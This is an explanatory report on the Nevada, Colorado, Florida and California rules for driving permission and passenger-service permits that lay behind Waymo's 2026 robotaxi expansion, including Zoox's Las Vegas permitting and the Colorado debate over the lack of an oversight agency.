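# State rules in Nevada, Colorado and Florida behind Waymo's 2026 driverless expansion

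## What Waymo announced in July 2026 and what permissions a robotaxi needs

A robotaxi is a car for hire that drives itself, with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 in the United States by May 2026. The federal government regulates how manufacturers build the car, and each state decides whether the car may use its roads without a human driver. Some states also require a separate permit before a company carries the public or charges a fare. A company may therefore need almost no paperwork in one state and approvals from two agencies in another.

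On 8 July 2026 Waymo announced in a blog post, *From the road* (2026), that it would "soon begin driving fully autonomously, without a human specialist behind the wheel" in four more cities: Las Vegas, Denver, Tampa and San Diego. Its employees would ride first and the public would follow "soon", but Waymo gave no date.

Press accounts from that week differ slightly from the post and from each other. *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that driverless rides had started in Las Vegas that same day, citing a Waymo post on X and a CNBC story. CBT News, in *Waymo launching driverless rides in four new cities*, said the public would be riding by the end of the year, a deadline that Waymo did not give in its blog post. Quartz reported no timeline. A first employee trip in Las Vegas may have taken place on 8 July, but Waymo wrote about all four cities in the future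 tense, and either way the public could not yet hail a driverless car in any of them. Public rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa began in September, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

### What the car must be able to do without a driver

Engineers and lawmakers sort self-driving features on a scale from 0 to 5, defined in standard J3016 from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers). The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes the levels roughly as follows. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking. A level 1 car gives continuous help with one task, such as staying in the middle of the lane or keeping a distance from the car ahead. Level 2 combines such features while the human keeps watching the road. A level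 3 car drives itself in some conditions, and the human must take over when it reaches its limits. A level 4 car needs no human within its limits. A level 5 car would have no limits, and none is on sale.

Waymo's robotaxis are level 4. Statutes commonly group levels 4 and 5 as "fully autonomous vehicles". The automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is engaged. The step from level 3 to level 4 is awkward for legislatures because, through level 3, there is still a state-licensed person in the driver's seat whom the police can ticket.

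The limits of a level 4 car are called its operational design domain, which consists of the roads, speeds, weather and places for which the company designed the system. Weather matters in Denver, where a robotaxi that could not handle snow would be out of service for a fair part of the winter. Quartz reported that the Ojai, one of the vehicles Waymo planned to use there, runs on driving software that the company built with snowier roads in mind, after training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York.

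In California the domain also has legal force. A manufacturer must identify the domain when applying to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and must apply again before sending cars into new areas. Waymo therefore needed a new approval for San Diego, even though it already had permission to run driverless cars in San Francisco and parts of the Los Angeles area.

When something breaks, a level 4 car can't hand the problem to a human as a level 3 system can, so it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a reasonably safe state such as a full stop. How safe that is depends largely on where the car stops. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the city's buses and trolleys, opposed Waymo's expansion in early 2026 partly because it feared that Waymo cars would shut down and block streets or trolley tracks. It gave the San Francisco power outage of December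 2025 as an example. Its objection appears in the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the agency that authorizes passenger service in autonomous vehicles. A similar problem occurred over the Fourth of July weekend, days before the announcement, when a group of Waymo cars in San Francisco sat in gridlock until their batteries ran out.

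### Permission to drive and permission to carry passengers

Driving permission is the legal right to run a car without a human driver on public roads. Passenger-service permission, where a state requires it, is the legal right to carry the public or charge fares. A taxi company with human drivers rarely has to think about driving permission because its drivers have their own licenses. A robotaxi company has to obtain both permissions, or establish that the state requires only one or neither.

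In California, a different agency grants each permission. The DMV issues a permit to deploy the cars once it finds that they pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The CPUC builds on that permit by reviewing passenger safety. The company must file a Passenger Safety Plan that explains how riders will recognize the right car and reach someone during the trip, what the company will do if a hostile person approaches, and how all of this will work for riders who are blind or have limited mobility. When CPUC staff reviewed Waymo's plan in 2026, they asked for more detail on how the company keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions.

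The approvals a company needs can depend on who sits in the car and whether they pay. For example, a company may need different approvals to carry different passengers in the same driverless car in San Diego.

Waymo can carry its own engineers as passengers with permission from the DMV alone and needs no passenger permit from the CPUC. The commission's instructions to applicants, *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Drivered and Driverless Pilot and Phase I Deployment Programs* (2024), define members of the public as people who are not employees, contractors or designees of the manufacturer.

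To give members of the public free driverless rides, a company needs the DMV's driverless testing permit. From the CPUC, it needs authority as a charter-party carrier, a general license for chartered passenger transport, and a permit under the driverless pilot program. Before it can qualify, it must have run a representative car on California's public roads for at least 30 days under the DMV permit. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* also requires the company to keep a communication link open between passengers and its remote operators throughout the ride.

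A testing permit no longer suffices once a member of the public pays for a ride. The company then needs the DMV's deployment permit and the CPUC's driverless deployment permit. It must request the CPUC permit through an advice letter, a formal filing that anyone may protest, and must file another for later changes that materially affect its safety plan. The DMV overhauled its regulations on 28 April 2026, but this did not alter the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis, as the law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

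When Waymo made its announcement in July 2026, it had only one of the two permissions it needed to sell driverless rides in San Diego. The DMV had approved its wider operating area on 21 November 2025, but CPUC staff did not approve the matching passenger plan until 14 August 2026. In between, Waymo could put its employees in driverless cars there but could not sell rides. This partly explains why Waymo said in its July post that employees would ride first. But Waymo planned the same order for Tampa, and Florida requires no passenger permit of this kind, so the company must also prefer to start this way in new cities.

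### What Washington, the states and the cities each control

States, not federal agencies, decide whether a robotaxi may carry passengers for hire, which is why a utilities commission reads robotaxi safety plans. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, regulates the vehicles. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, airbags and steering columns. It also investigates defects and can require a manufacturer to recall its cars. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, NHTSA's 2017 guidance, lists the states' responsibilities: licensing human drivers, registering vehicles, making and enforcing traffic law, inspecting cars if they choose to, and regulating insurance and liability.

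NHTSA wrote many of the federal design standards for cars with a driver, a steering wheel and pedals, and most level 4 services so far have complied by leaving those controls in the car. A manufacturer that wants to remove them can petition for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. By March 2026 NHTSA had granted one such exemption for an automated vehicle, a low-speed model from Nuro, and was considering a petition from Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, according to the Congressional Research Service.

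The larger gap in the federal rules is that they include no driving test for software. On 3 September 2026 the US Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for "automated vehicle competency" in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Until those exist, NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong, through recalls and the crash reports it collects under the Standing General Order. CBT News lists a recall of 3,900 Waymo robotaxis in June 2026, after vehicles had entered construction zones. That was nearly the whole fleet, which had numbered about 4,000 the month before. A recall applies in every state, whatever permits the company holds there, though the remedy may be only an over-the-air software update.

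This gap leaves the states a good deal of room. Once a federal safety standard is in effect, a state or city may keep its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if the two are identical. Because there is no federal standard for driving competence, a state rule on that subject has little federal law to conflict with. Federal competency standards could change this, and how much would depend on what NHTSA puts in them.

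For now, the division between federal and state authority has not changed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reads the September strategy as leaving vehicle and equipment safety to NHTSA, and licensing, registration and traffic enforcement to the states. Some members of Congress want to expand federal authority considerably. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced on 10 February 2026, would set national safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). By that month, 43 states had enacted such laws.

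Cities have the least say. State legislatures often bar cities and counties from making their own rules for automated vehicles (preemption). San Diego's transit system had no more leverage in California's permit process. The transit system argued that local governments should have a voice in whether robotaxis come to their streets. CPUC staff replied that local control was a broader policy question they could not take up while reviewing one company's filing, and that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road. The transit system regulates San Diego's taxicabs but has no authority over robotaxis.

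### Which agency grants what in the four states

Nevada, Colorado, Florida and California each combine the two permissions differently. Nevada lets companies self-certify their cars, accepting their declaration that a vehicle meets the legal requirements without giving it a road test. It separately licenses any business that connects passengers to fully autonomous vehicles for compensation as an "autonomous vehicle network company". Colorado also focuses on the carrying of paying passengers. Florida law has a category for robotaxi services, the "on-demand autonomous vehicle network", but no specific permit for it.

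| State and city | Driving permission | Passenger-service permission |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada (Las Vegas) | Department of Motor Vehicles, on the company's self-certification | Nevada Transportation Authority |
| Colorado (Denver) | No agency, provided the car can obey the traffic laws that apply to it | Colorado Public Utilities Commission |
| Florida (Tampa) | No agency; state statute allows driverless operation | No agency; state statute allows on-demand autonomous vehicle networks |
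| California (San Diego) | Department of Motor Vehicles | California Public Utilities Commission |

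## Nevada from 2011 to 2017: one law for the car and another for the fare

Nevada passed a law on autonomous vehicles six years before it passed one on charging passengers to ride in them. The first law, Assembly Bill 511 of 2011, had the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) write rules for autonomous vehicles. That October the DMV's *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011) defined the technology broadly, as artificial intelligence, sensors and other equipment that let a vehicle drive itself without a human actively controlling and continuously monitoring it.

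The final regulation, the Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), took effect on 1 March 2012 and was written mostly for cars with a licensed person in charge. Nevada drivers needed an endorsement on their license to use a car in autonomous mode, and companies needed a license to test one. But the regulation also defined the operator as whoever engages the system, even if that person is not in the car. That definition is still in force, though the rules no longer include the endorsement.

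A second act, in 2013, required companies to provide insurance or a bond before testing and to keep a human operator in the car who could take over at once. It also shielded manufacturers from liability for defects that someone else introduced by converting their cars.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) overhauled these rules. The bill began in the governor's office, and its sponsors prefiled it on 17 November 2016, according to the Nevada Legislature (2016). The witness list for the Assembly transportation committee's hearing included two Waymo representatives, General Motors, Uber and the chair of the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA), according to the Nevada Legislature's minutes.

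Assembly Bill 69 rewrote chapter 482A of the Nevada Revised Statutes, which covers the vehicles, and created chapter 706B, which covers companies that carry passengers in them. The DMV administers chapter 482A, and the NTA administers chapter 706B. Each agency's regulations appear in the Nevada Administrative Code under the same chapter number, and most of the current text of both sets took effect on 30 August 2018.

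### Driving with nobody on board

The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* uses the SAE scale and counts level 3 cars as "autonomous vehicles", though not as fully autonomous ones. Section 482A.070 keeps the older rule that a human operator must sit where they can take immediate manual control, but exempts fully autonomous vehicles that can reach a minimal risk condition when their driving system fails. A company may test or operate such a car with nobody inside.

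The statute sets no standard for where the car should stop, so a car that halts in a traffic lane could arguably satisfy it.

Section 482A.080 requires an autonomous vehicle with a human operator to be capable of obeying traffic law, but section 482A.070 carries over only the minimal-risk requirement to a car without one. Read literally, the chapter oddly never makes the ability to obey traffic law a condition of driverless operation. This probably matters little in practice, because the DMV's testing form includes that assurance for every car and the traffic laws apply on the road anyway. Section 482A.200 bars reading a Nevada traffic law as requiring a human driver in a fully autonomous vehicle, and it treats the driving system as performing the physical acts that the law requires of a driver.

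### Testing and operation

Nevada distinguishes between testing an autonomous car and operating one, and testing requires more paperwork. To test one, a company must first show the DMV that it has $5 million in insurance or self-insurance, or post a bond, cash or other security for the same amount. It then lists each car by its identification number on the Nevada DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Registry Application* (2024).

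The company's principal agent initials statements under penalty of perjury. The agent certifies that every car has the federal certification label (or an approved federal exemption) and can obey Nevada's traffic laws. For a car with nobody inside, the agent also certifies that it can reach a minimal risk condition. A car that can't must have a human operator inside.

A company pays $100 for a testing certificate and $20.50 for each new set of red license plates. After accepting an application, the DMV takes seven to ten business days to process it. The company must keep the certificate in the car, where a police officer can reach it even if no one is inside.

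The Nevada DMV neither tests nor certifies vehicles before testing begins, and it does not issue permits by level of automation, according to its 11 February 2026 presentation, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

To go beyond testing, a company needs a certificate of compliance and an ordinary vehicle registration. Nevada uses the term "certificate of compliance" for two documents. In the regulations, the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* of the Administrative Code uses it for a document the company submits to certify that the car meets sections 482A.070 and 482A.080. In the DMV's account, the company submits a packet (listed as form OBL 326A on the Nevada DMV's *Register a Vehicle* page), and the department reviews it and issues the certificate. In both cases, the company provides the assurance about the car.

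This self-certification covers one make, model and year, so a company that puts its technology into a different model must submit another packet. New driving software in the same model does not appear to require one, although it may change how the car drives far more than a change of model would.

The rules also allow a licensed "autonomous vehicle certification facility" to issue the certificate in place of the manufacturer or developer. To get a license, a facility must pay $300, post $500,000 in security and certify that it has the expertise to judge the safety of autonomous vehicles. Companies don't have to use a facility, however, because they can certify their own cars.

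Once a company moves from testing to operation, the DMV no longer requires a bond or collects crash reports under this program, and it charges no certification fee for operation. The car still needs the insurance that Nevada requires of any registered vehicle: $25,000 for one person's injuries, $50,000 for everyone injured in a crash and $20,000 for property damage. A legislature may reasonably demand more security for testing than for operation, but because companies self-certify, they largely decide when testing ends.

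### What the DMV may not add

The DMV could not make up for this by writing stricter rules. Section 482A.100 allows it to adopt regulations on testing and operation only if they "do not impose additional requirements" beyond those in the chapter. Those regulations cannot take effect until 180 days after adoption.

The section lists what the regulations may cover. The DMV may require certification by the company or by a licensed facility, and it may license those facilities. It may also make rules on plates, registration, and the licensing and training of drivers, so long as they don't conflict with the chapter or unreasonably impede autonomous vehicles. The list doesn't include a state road test, a minimum number of test miles, or a written argument from the company that its car is safe enough. The DMV would very likely have to go back to the legislature to require any of these.

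Nevada's DMV, unlike California's, does not have to find that a car poses no unreasonable risk. It can ask for information to establish whether a car is fully autonomous and what type of driving system it has, but this information is for classifying the car, not for judging how well it drives.

Outsiders can't easily check the filings either. The regulations make documents about the testing or operation of autonomous vehicles confidential unless the company consents to their release or a court orders it. (The testing form nevertheless warns companies to leave out proprietary information, because the department is subject to public records requests.)

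### "For compensation" and Zoox's free rides

A certified and registered car may drive around Las Vegas empty. The second law, the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B*, governs whether it may also pick up paying passengers. Section 706B.030 defines an autonomous vehicle network company as an entity that, "for compensation, connects a passenger to a fully autonomous vehicle". Such a company needs an NTA permit to do business in Nevada.

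The chapter does not make clear whether a company giving free rides needs a permit. The words "for compensation" suggest that it does not, because it would not be a network company. But the duty to disclose rates applies "if a fare is charged", and receipts must itemize the fare "if any", so the drafters evidently expected permit holders to give some free rides. The chapter also does not define compensation. If a casino paid for its guests' rides, the company would arguably be working for compensation even though no passenger paid.

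Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, began testing converted Toyota Highlanders in Las Vegas in 2019 and added its purpose-built robotaxis in June 2023, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox's Las Vegas robotaxi service moved closer to reality with federal exemption*. The first riders were Zoox employees, who traveled under the DMV's testing authorization. Vegas Inc's *Robotaxis green-lighted to hit Las Vegas roads* described that deployment as a step toward the first public riders. Employee rides are a simple case under section 706B.030 because nobody is selling them.

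Zoox then applied to the NTA for a permit. The NTA's *Notice of Application* (2025) describes a service in a specified part of Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, with up to 100 vehicles in the first 12 months. While the application was pending, the NTA gave Zoox temporary authority. The NTA's *Order and Permit* (2025), dated 18 June 2025, allowed the company to carry passengers "as free rides only" with at most 65 vehicles.

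Two months later Zoox still could not charge fares. An NTA spokeswoman told the Review-Journal that the paid permit would follow once Zoox submitted several compliance items the commissioners had requested at its hearing. Zoox opened its service to the public in September 2025 at selected stops on the Strip. Fortune (2025) reported that the rides were free because Zoox had no regulatory approval to charge for them.

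Zoox therefore gave the public free rides under an NTA permit, so its case doesn't show that free rides in Nevada need only the DMV's paperwork. But the order doesn't settle whether the law required Zoox to have the permit. Zoox had already applied to run a paid service, and the temporary authority was part of that application. A company that never plans to charge might still argue that chapter 706B does not apply to it.

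Federal rules, as well as Nevada's, kept Zoox from charging fares. Its robotaxi has no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors, so it does not meet federal design standards. NHTSA gave it an exemption in August 2025 that let it keep operating, but Zoox needed another to charge fares. Josh Funk and Ty O'Neil of the Associated Press reported that this second approval came at the end of July 2026. Zoox planned to begin charging fares in Las Vegas on 10 August, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026), eleven months after it had opened to the public. A robotaxi with ordinary controls would not have had to wait for federal approval.

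### Getting the fare permit

On paper, the NTA has little freedom to refuse a permit. Under section 706B.130, it "shall" issue one within 30 days once it has a completed application and determines that the applicant meets the requirements. The chapter has no test of whether Las Vegas needs more robotaxis or how they would affect taxi drivers' incomes.

The 30 days appear to start only when the NTA determines that the applicant qualifies, and the chapter sets no deadline for that determination, so the whole process could take longer. The NTA's regulations, in the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* of the Administrative Code, add further steps. The agency has 10 business days to point out anything missing from an application, and the applicant then has 15 working days to supply it. The NTA must also publish a notice with a deadline for protests, and it may hold a hearing. The notice of Zoox's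 application dates from January 2025, and the company was still waiting for its permit to charge fares in August.

The agency can also limit the size of a fleet, though much of the choice is left to the applicant. Under section 706B.310 of the Administrative Code, the permit records a limit based on the application fee. An applicant pays $6,000 to use up to 100 vehicles in the first 12 months, $30,000 for up to 500, $60,000 for up to 1,000, and so on up to $420,000 for 7,000. Each of these fees works out to $60 per vehicle if the company uses its full allowance. Larger fleets pay a flat $500,000. The fee is unlikely to limit the fleet of a company of Waymo's size.

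In practice the NTA has started companies with fewer vehicles. Zoox applied for 100 and got 65 under its temporary authority, which matches none of the fee levels. Tesla began with 10 cars on a restricted part of the Strip, at no more than 45 miles per hour, and Gioino (2026) suggests in Fortune that the NTA was using Zoox's gradual rollout as a template. On 20 August 2026, a day after that article appeared, the commissioners approved Tesla for up to 5,000 vehicles in its first 12 months and Waymo for up to 1,000. The small numbers seem to apply during the trial period, and the fee scale applies once the NTA approves the full application.

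### What a permit holder owes its passengers

Most of chapter 706B reads like a taxi code adapted for a phone app. The company must publish its rates and how it calculates them, offer an estimate before the passenger gets in, and send an electronic receipt showing the trip's endpoints, time and distance. It must file its base rate with the NTA and can't charge more than that rate in an emergency. It may not accept cash, and it must give the passenger the car's license plate number before the ride.

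Some of the rules still address the conduct of human taxi drivers. The NTA's ban on soliciting passengers covers shouting, waving signs and ringing bells. A company also may not take a passenger on a longer route than necessary, but the legislature made an exception for the technology. The NTA may not count a detour as a violation if it is consistent with the car's operational design domain or technological capabilities. If a robotaxi avoids the freeway because the company did not design it for freeways, the passenger may pay for the longer trip and have no grounds for complaint under this rule.

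The company must adopt a policy against discrimination and may not charge a person with a physical disability extra because of the disability. It must let passengers indicate that they need a wheelchair-accessible car. If it can't send one, it must direct the passenger to a provider that can, if there is one. Chapter 706B therefore doesn't require a robotaxi company to own any wheelchair-accessible vehicles, although the NTA's regulations require it to follow federal disability rules where they apply.

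The company must inspect each car, or have it inspected, before it enters service and at least once a year after that. The inspection must cover the car's functioning and safety under chapter 482A and federal law. After the inspection, the company also self-certifies the car by sending an affidavit to the NTA, which may issue a windshield decal.

The company must have at least $1.5 million of insurance for any one crash that happens while it is providing "transportation services". The chapter defines that period narrowly, from when the company accepts a ride request until all the passengers have left the car. The requirement therefore applies if a robotaxi hits a cyclist on its way to collect someone. If the car is circling empty and waiting for a request, Nevada law appears to require only the much lower minimum for ordinary cars, though a large company would probably carry more. The NTA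 must report regularly to the legislature on whether the $1.5 million is enough, using crash figures from the companies.

### What each agency can examine

The legislature also separated the two agencies' authority. Section 706B.080 prohibits the NTA from adopting regulations that conflict with chapter 482A or "regulate any matter" described in it. Under the NTA's own rules, its staff may stop a robotaxi that is available for rides and look at its markings and decal, but they may not inspect it for compliance with chapter 482A.

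If Waymo's cars began driving into closed construction zones in Las Vegas, the fault behind the company's federal recall in June 2026, the NTA could take complaints from passengers and ask for the trip and crash records it needed to investigate them. It could not demand proprietary information or examine the cars' ability to drive. The DMV, the only state agency with authority over the technology, could ask whether the company's certification was still true. But the only performance standards it can apply are traffic law and the ability to reach a minimal risk condition, and it can't write new ones. NHTSA would handle the detailed engineering questions.

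So a company can satisfy both Nevada agencies without either one watching its car drive. This is less alarming with Waymo, which had a long driverless record in other states by 2026, than with a newcomer, but the law treats them the same way.

When it announced the August 2026 approvals, the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA, 2026) said that companies need its prior approval to change their operational design domain, service boundaries or operating parameters. This comes close to what section 706B.080 forbids, since chapter 482A defines the operational design domain. The NTA could answer that it is only holding companies to the service they applied for. Zoox, for example, asked for a permit within a specified domain. A company that wanted to expand quickly would still have a reasonable argument against the approval requirement.

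Even the officials involved find the arrangement hard to follow. In a February 2026 presentation, the DMV described a new traffic-safety working group that first met in January and aimed to make the process and responsibilities clearer to agencies, companies and the public.

### Las Vegas, Clark County and the airport

Local governments have almost no say over autonomous vehicles. Section 482A.110 voids any local rule about the technology of an automated driving system and bars local governments from imposing a tax, fee or other requirement on an autonomous vehicle or the person who operates it. Chapter 706B repeats much of this preemption for companies with an NTA permit. A city can't require its own robotaxi permit or write traffic rules for robotaxis alone, but it can enforce rules that apply to everyone who drives there and ask for an ordinary business license.

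Airports are the exception, because section 706B.290 lets an airport or its governing body require a permit, charge a fee and set other conditions for robotaxis that operate there. The ban in chapter 482A contains no matching exception, but the NTA still treats the airport's consent as necessary. Its August 2026 approvals cover an area that includes Harry Reid International Airport, but a company may not serve the airport until the Clark County Department of Aviation authorizes it.

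Las Vegas depends on visitors, so this gives the county control over some of the most valuable trips. Zoox had carried the public around the Strip for almost a year before it began serving Harry Reid, its first airport, in September 2026, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026).

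## Colorado from 2017 to 2026: driverless cars allowed without a vehicle permit

Since 9 August 2017, anyone may use an automated driving system on Colorado's roads if the system can comply with the law. No agency is responsible for checking this beforehand, and Colorado has no equivalent of the certification packet that companies file with Nevada's DMV.

The rule comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 17-213* (2017), which passed with support from both parties, according to CPR News' *Lawmakers Put ‘Light Touch’ On Regulations* (2017). In the bill, legislators noted that more than 600 people had died on Colorado's roads in 2016 and reasoned that, since human error contributes to most crashes, automated driving could cut traffic deaths by up to 90 percent. That estimate assumes the machines would make very few errors of their own, which nobody could have known in 2017. The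 legislators also expected the technology to affect transit workers' jobs and encouraged the state to study how.

The act covers only levels 4 and 5 of the SAE scale. Legislators considered cars at levels 0 to 3 already legal with a human driver inside and saw no need for a new law. In *Colorado requires drivers to be responsible*, the Colorado State Patrol reminded motorists in 2026 that those drivers remain responsible for what the car does.

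### What section 42-4-242 requires

The main provision is section 42-4-242 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, "Automated driving systems - safe harbor". Its first subsection lets a person use such a system to drive if the system "is capable of complying with every state and federal law" relevant to the task it is performing. FindLaw's *Automated driving systems*, current to January 2025, has the same wording, and Counsel Stack's 2026 copy, *Automated driving systems*, lists no amendment since 2017.

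The second subsection exempts automated driving systems from vehicle and traffic rules that by their nature regulate a human driver, "except for laws regulating the physical driving of a vehicle". A robotaxi therefore needs no driver's license but must stop at red lights.

Colorado's section requires a driverless car to be able to obey traffic law, which Nevada's rule for empty cars does not. It never mentions a minimal risk condition, which Nevada requires. If a robotaxi breaks down on a light-rail crossing in Denver, the only state rules it may have violated are the ordinary ones about where a vehicle may stop.

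The statute doesn't specify who judges whether a system is capable of complying. In practice the company decides, and it doesn't have to sign anything or tell the state what it concluded. Section 42-4-242 required no new filing when Waymo removed its staff from behind the wheel in Denver in the summer of 2026.

It would also be hard to prove the company wrong afterwards. One violation by a robotaxi doesn't show that its system is incapable of obeying the law, since many licensed drivers can obey a speed limit and still break it. The statute sets no failure rate, number of test miles or other measure of capability. A court might have to decide whether a system was capable after a serious crash, but the section offers little guidance because it leaves liability to existing state, federal and common law.

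### Systems that cannot comply

A company needs approval from the Colorado State Patrol and the Colorado Department of Transportation (CDOT) to test a driving system that can't obey every applicable law. Testing without approval is a class B traffic infraction, and a State Patrol officer with probable cause may also impound or immobilize the vehicle. The company gets the vehicle back once it obtains approval or swears, under penalty of perjury, that it intends to stop using the system in Colorado without approval.

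This subsection covers only testing. It provides no way to approve a non-compliant system for commercial service, and its penalty is for unapproved tests. A company that ran such a system commercially would presumably lose the safe harbor's protection, but the section sets no penalty for that.

The two agencies review applications through the Autonomous Mobility Task Force. TSS Colorado's *As autonomous vehicles proliferate, Colorado officials debate the need for more regulation* (2025) describes it as a body that must approve any autonomous vehicle before testing in the state. The statute is much narrower, since a company doesn't have to apply if it considers its system capable of complying with the law.

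The task force has mostly dealt with slow or specialized vehicles. Its approvals include driverless shuttles to a rail station and CDOT's crash-cushion trucks, which follow road crews to protect them from traffic. State approval did not guarantee that a system would work well in traffic. In 2021 the task force's members supported a shuttle service in Golden, west of Denver, run by the French company EasyMile. The city ended the service in 2022, after less than a year. Its former city manager, Jason Slowinski, said the shuttles seldom exceeded 10 miles per hour, stalled at roundabouts and caused several collisions, according to *As Waymo Rolls in Denver, Colorado Lacks Oversight Agency*, a late 2025 Denver Post report reprinted by Government Technology.

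CDOT must report to a legislative committee every September on the testing of automated driving systems. The section doesn't require companies to give CDOT any data for that report.

### Limits on cities and on state agencies

Senate Bill 17-213 also added a preemption clause, section 42-4-110(6), which bars political subdivisions from adopting or enforcing rules that set standards for an automated driving system "different from the standards set for a human driver". Denver can apply its parking and curbside rules to Waymo, but it can't keep robotaxis off a street that is open to other cars or set a lower speed limit for them.

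State agencies are under the same restriction, which was a late addition to the bill. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB17-213* (2017) named only local authorities, which could not "burden, regulate, or prohibit" the use of an automated driving system. The final clause restricts cities less, since it allows rules that treat human drivers and automated systems alike, but it also stops state agencies from setting a special driving standard for robotaxis. An agency could not easily avoid this limit by requiring the software to take the same road test as people, since the second subsection of 42-4-242 exempts these systems from the licensing law.

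Equal treatment still allows some local permits. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in August that Waymo will need a permit to serve Denver International Airport and must register as a commercial operator, as Uber and Lyft do. A State Patrol spokeswoman told the Sun that Waymo had an agreement to operate only in the city of Denver. Any such agreement does not come from the 2017 act, which applies statewide. Waymo set its own service area boundaries.

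### Which passenger permit fits a car without a driver

The safe harbor permits only driving. A company that carries passengers for compensation also needs authority from the Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC). Unlike Nevada's legislators, Colorado's have not created a category for robotaxis, so a robotaxi company has to fit one of the categories in the PUC's *Rules Regulating Transportation by Motor Vehicle* (4 CCR 723-6).

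| Category | What it covers | Fit for a robotaxi company |
|---|---|---|
| Common carrier | Taxi, shuttle, sightseeing, charter and scheduled services open to all | Possible, but the PUC must find that the public needs the service |
| Contract carrier | Transport under a special contract | Possible for a single client, such as an employer; poor for an app open to everyone |
| Large market taxicab service | Taxis on demand in ten counties, including Denver | Close |
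| Limited regulation carrier | Luxury limousines, charter buses and a few specialized services | Possible as a luxury limousine, if the service and the car meet the PUC's definitions |
| Transportation network company | Apps that connect riders to drivers, such as Uber and Lyft | Poor |

The transportation network company category is the hardest for Waymo to use, though it looks like the most natural fit. The rules define such a company as a business that uses a digital network "to connect riders to drivers", and treat it as neither owning nor controlling the drivers' personal vehicles. Waymo has no drivers to connect riders to, and it runs its own fleet.

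A large market taxicab service carries any passenger on demand for compensation, and the first passenger has the car to themselves unless they agree to share. A Waymo ride fits this description quite well. The company needs a PUC permit, but it isn't a common carrier and doesn't need the certificate of public convenience and necessity that an ordinary taxi carrier needs. This matters a good deal to a newcomer because existing taxi companies could otherwise argue that Denver already has enough taxis.

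A luxury limousine carrier also needs only a permit, and small operators usually choose this category. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *6020 Report for 2024* (2024) lists 1,022 luxury limousine permits for 2023, compared with 15 for large market taxis and five for transportation network companies.

The rules for all of these categories assume a driver. A taxicab may have at most eight seats "including the Driver", and the driver carries out the daily vehicle inspection. Carriers keep driver qualification files, and the PUC counts drivers' hours on duty. The exemption in section 42-4-242 doesn't remove these requirements, because it covers only provisions in title 42 of the state's statutes and the PUC regulates carriers mainly under title 40. A robotaxi company could have a depot worker inspect the car each morning, but it can't keep a driver qualification file for software. The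 sensible reading is that rules about drivers don't apply when a car has none, though this isn't in the PUC's general definitions.

The Colorado PUC's rules define compensation as any money, property, service or thing of value that a carrier charges or receives, "whether directly or indirectly". This definition covers rides that a hotel or casino buys for its guests, which Nevada's law leaves unclear. It probably excludes rides that nobody pays for in any form, and Waymo's employee rides unless they count as a job benefit.

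Taxi companies have challenged part of Waymo's state permitting, arguing that driverless cars compete unfairly and raise safety concerns, according to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026).

### The dispute over a missing oversight agency

Kevin Bommer, director of the Colorado Municipal League, which represents the state's cities and towns, complained in late 2025 that the 2017 law gave "blanket approval" to driverless cars and left nobody in charge. If a member city asked whom to talk to at the state about the cars, he told the Denver Post, "I wouldn't know where to send them." Denver's transportation officials did not know at the time where Waymo kept its cars. Neither the city nor the state could tell the newspaper whether Waymo would share information about riders or whether its cybersecurity was good enough.

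State Representative Jenny Willford also wants state oversight and guardrails, according to Westword's *Buckle Up* (2025). The Colorado Independent Drivers Union planned to ask legislators to ban autonomous cabs for at least ten years. Its members worry most about their jobs, which a safety regulator would not protect.

CDOT's director, Shoshana Lew, defended having no regulator until self-driving vehicles are established, and expected the PUC and other agencies to oversee them eventually. Kay Kelly, who heads CDOT's innovation office, pointed legislators to reports that autonomous vehicles had reduced serious crashes elsewhere. Skyler McKinley, a transportation official who works with the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, accepted reasonable safety rules but warned that companies can move their testing to other states if Colorado adopts the wrong ones. Waymo has praised the state's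 "welcoming regulatory environment".

Governor Jared Polis has relied on the existing law and on the task force. In a 2025 veto letter, he wrote that new restrictions "would risk undermining a process that is currently working", according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. This is a weak reply to Bommer, because the process applies to systems that cannot yet obey the law, and Waymo says its system can. Lew acknowledged that the task force is only advisory. Polis credited the 2017 act with establishing it, although the act never mentions a task force.

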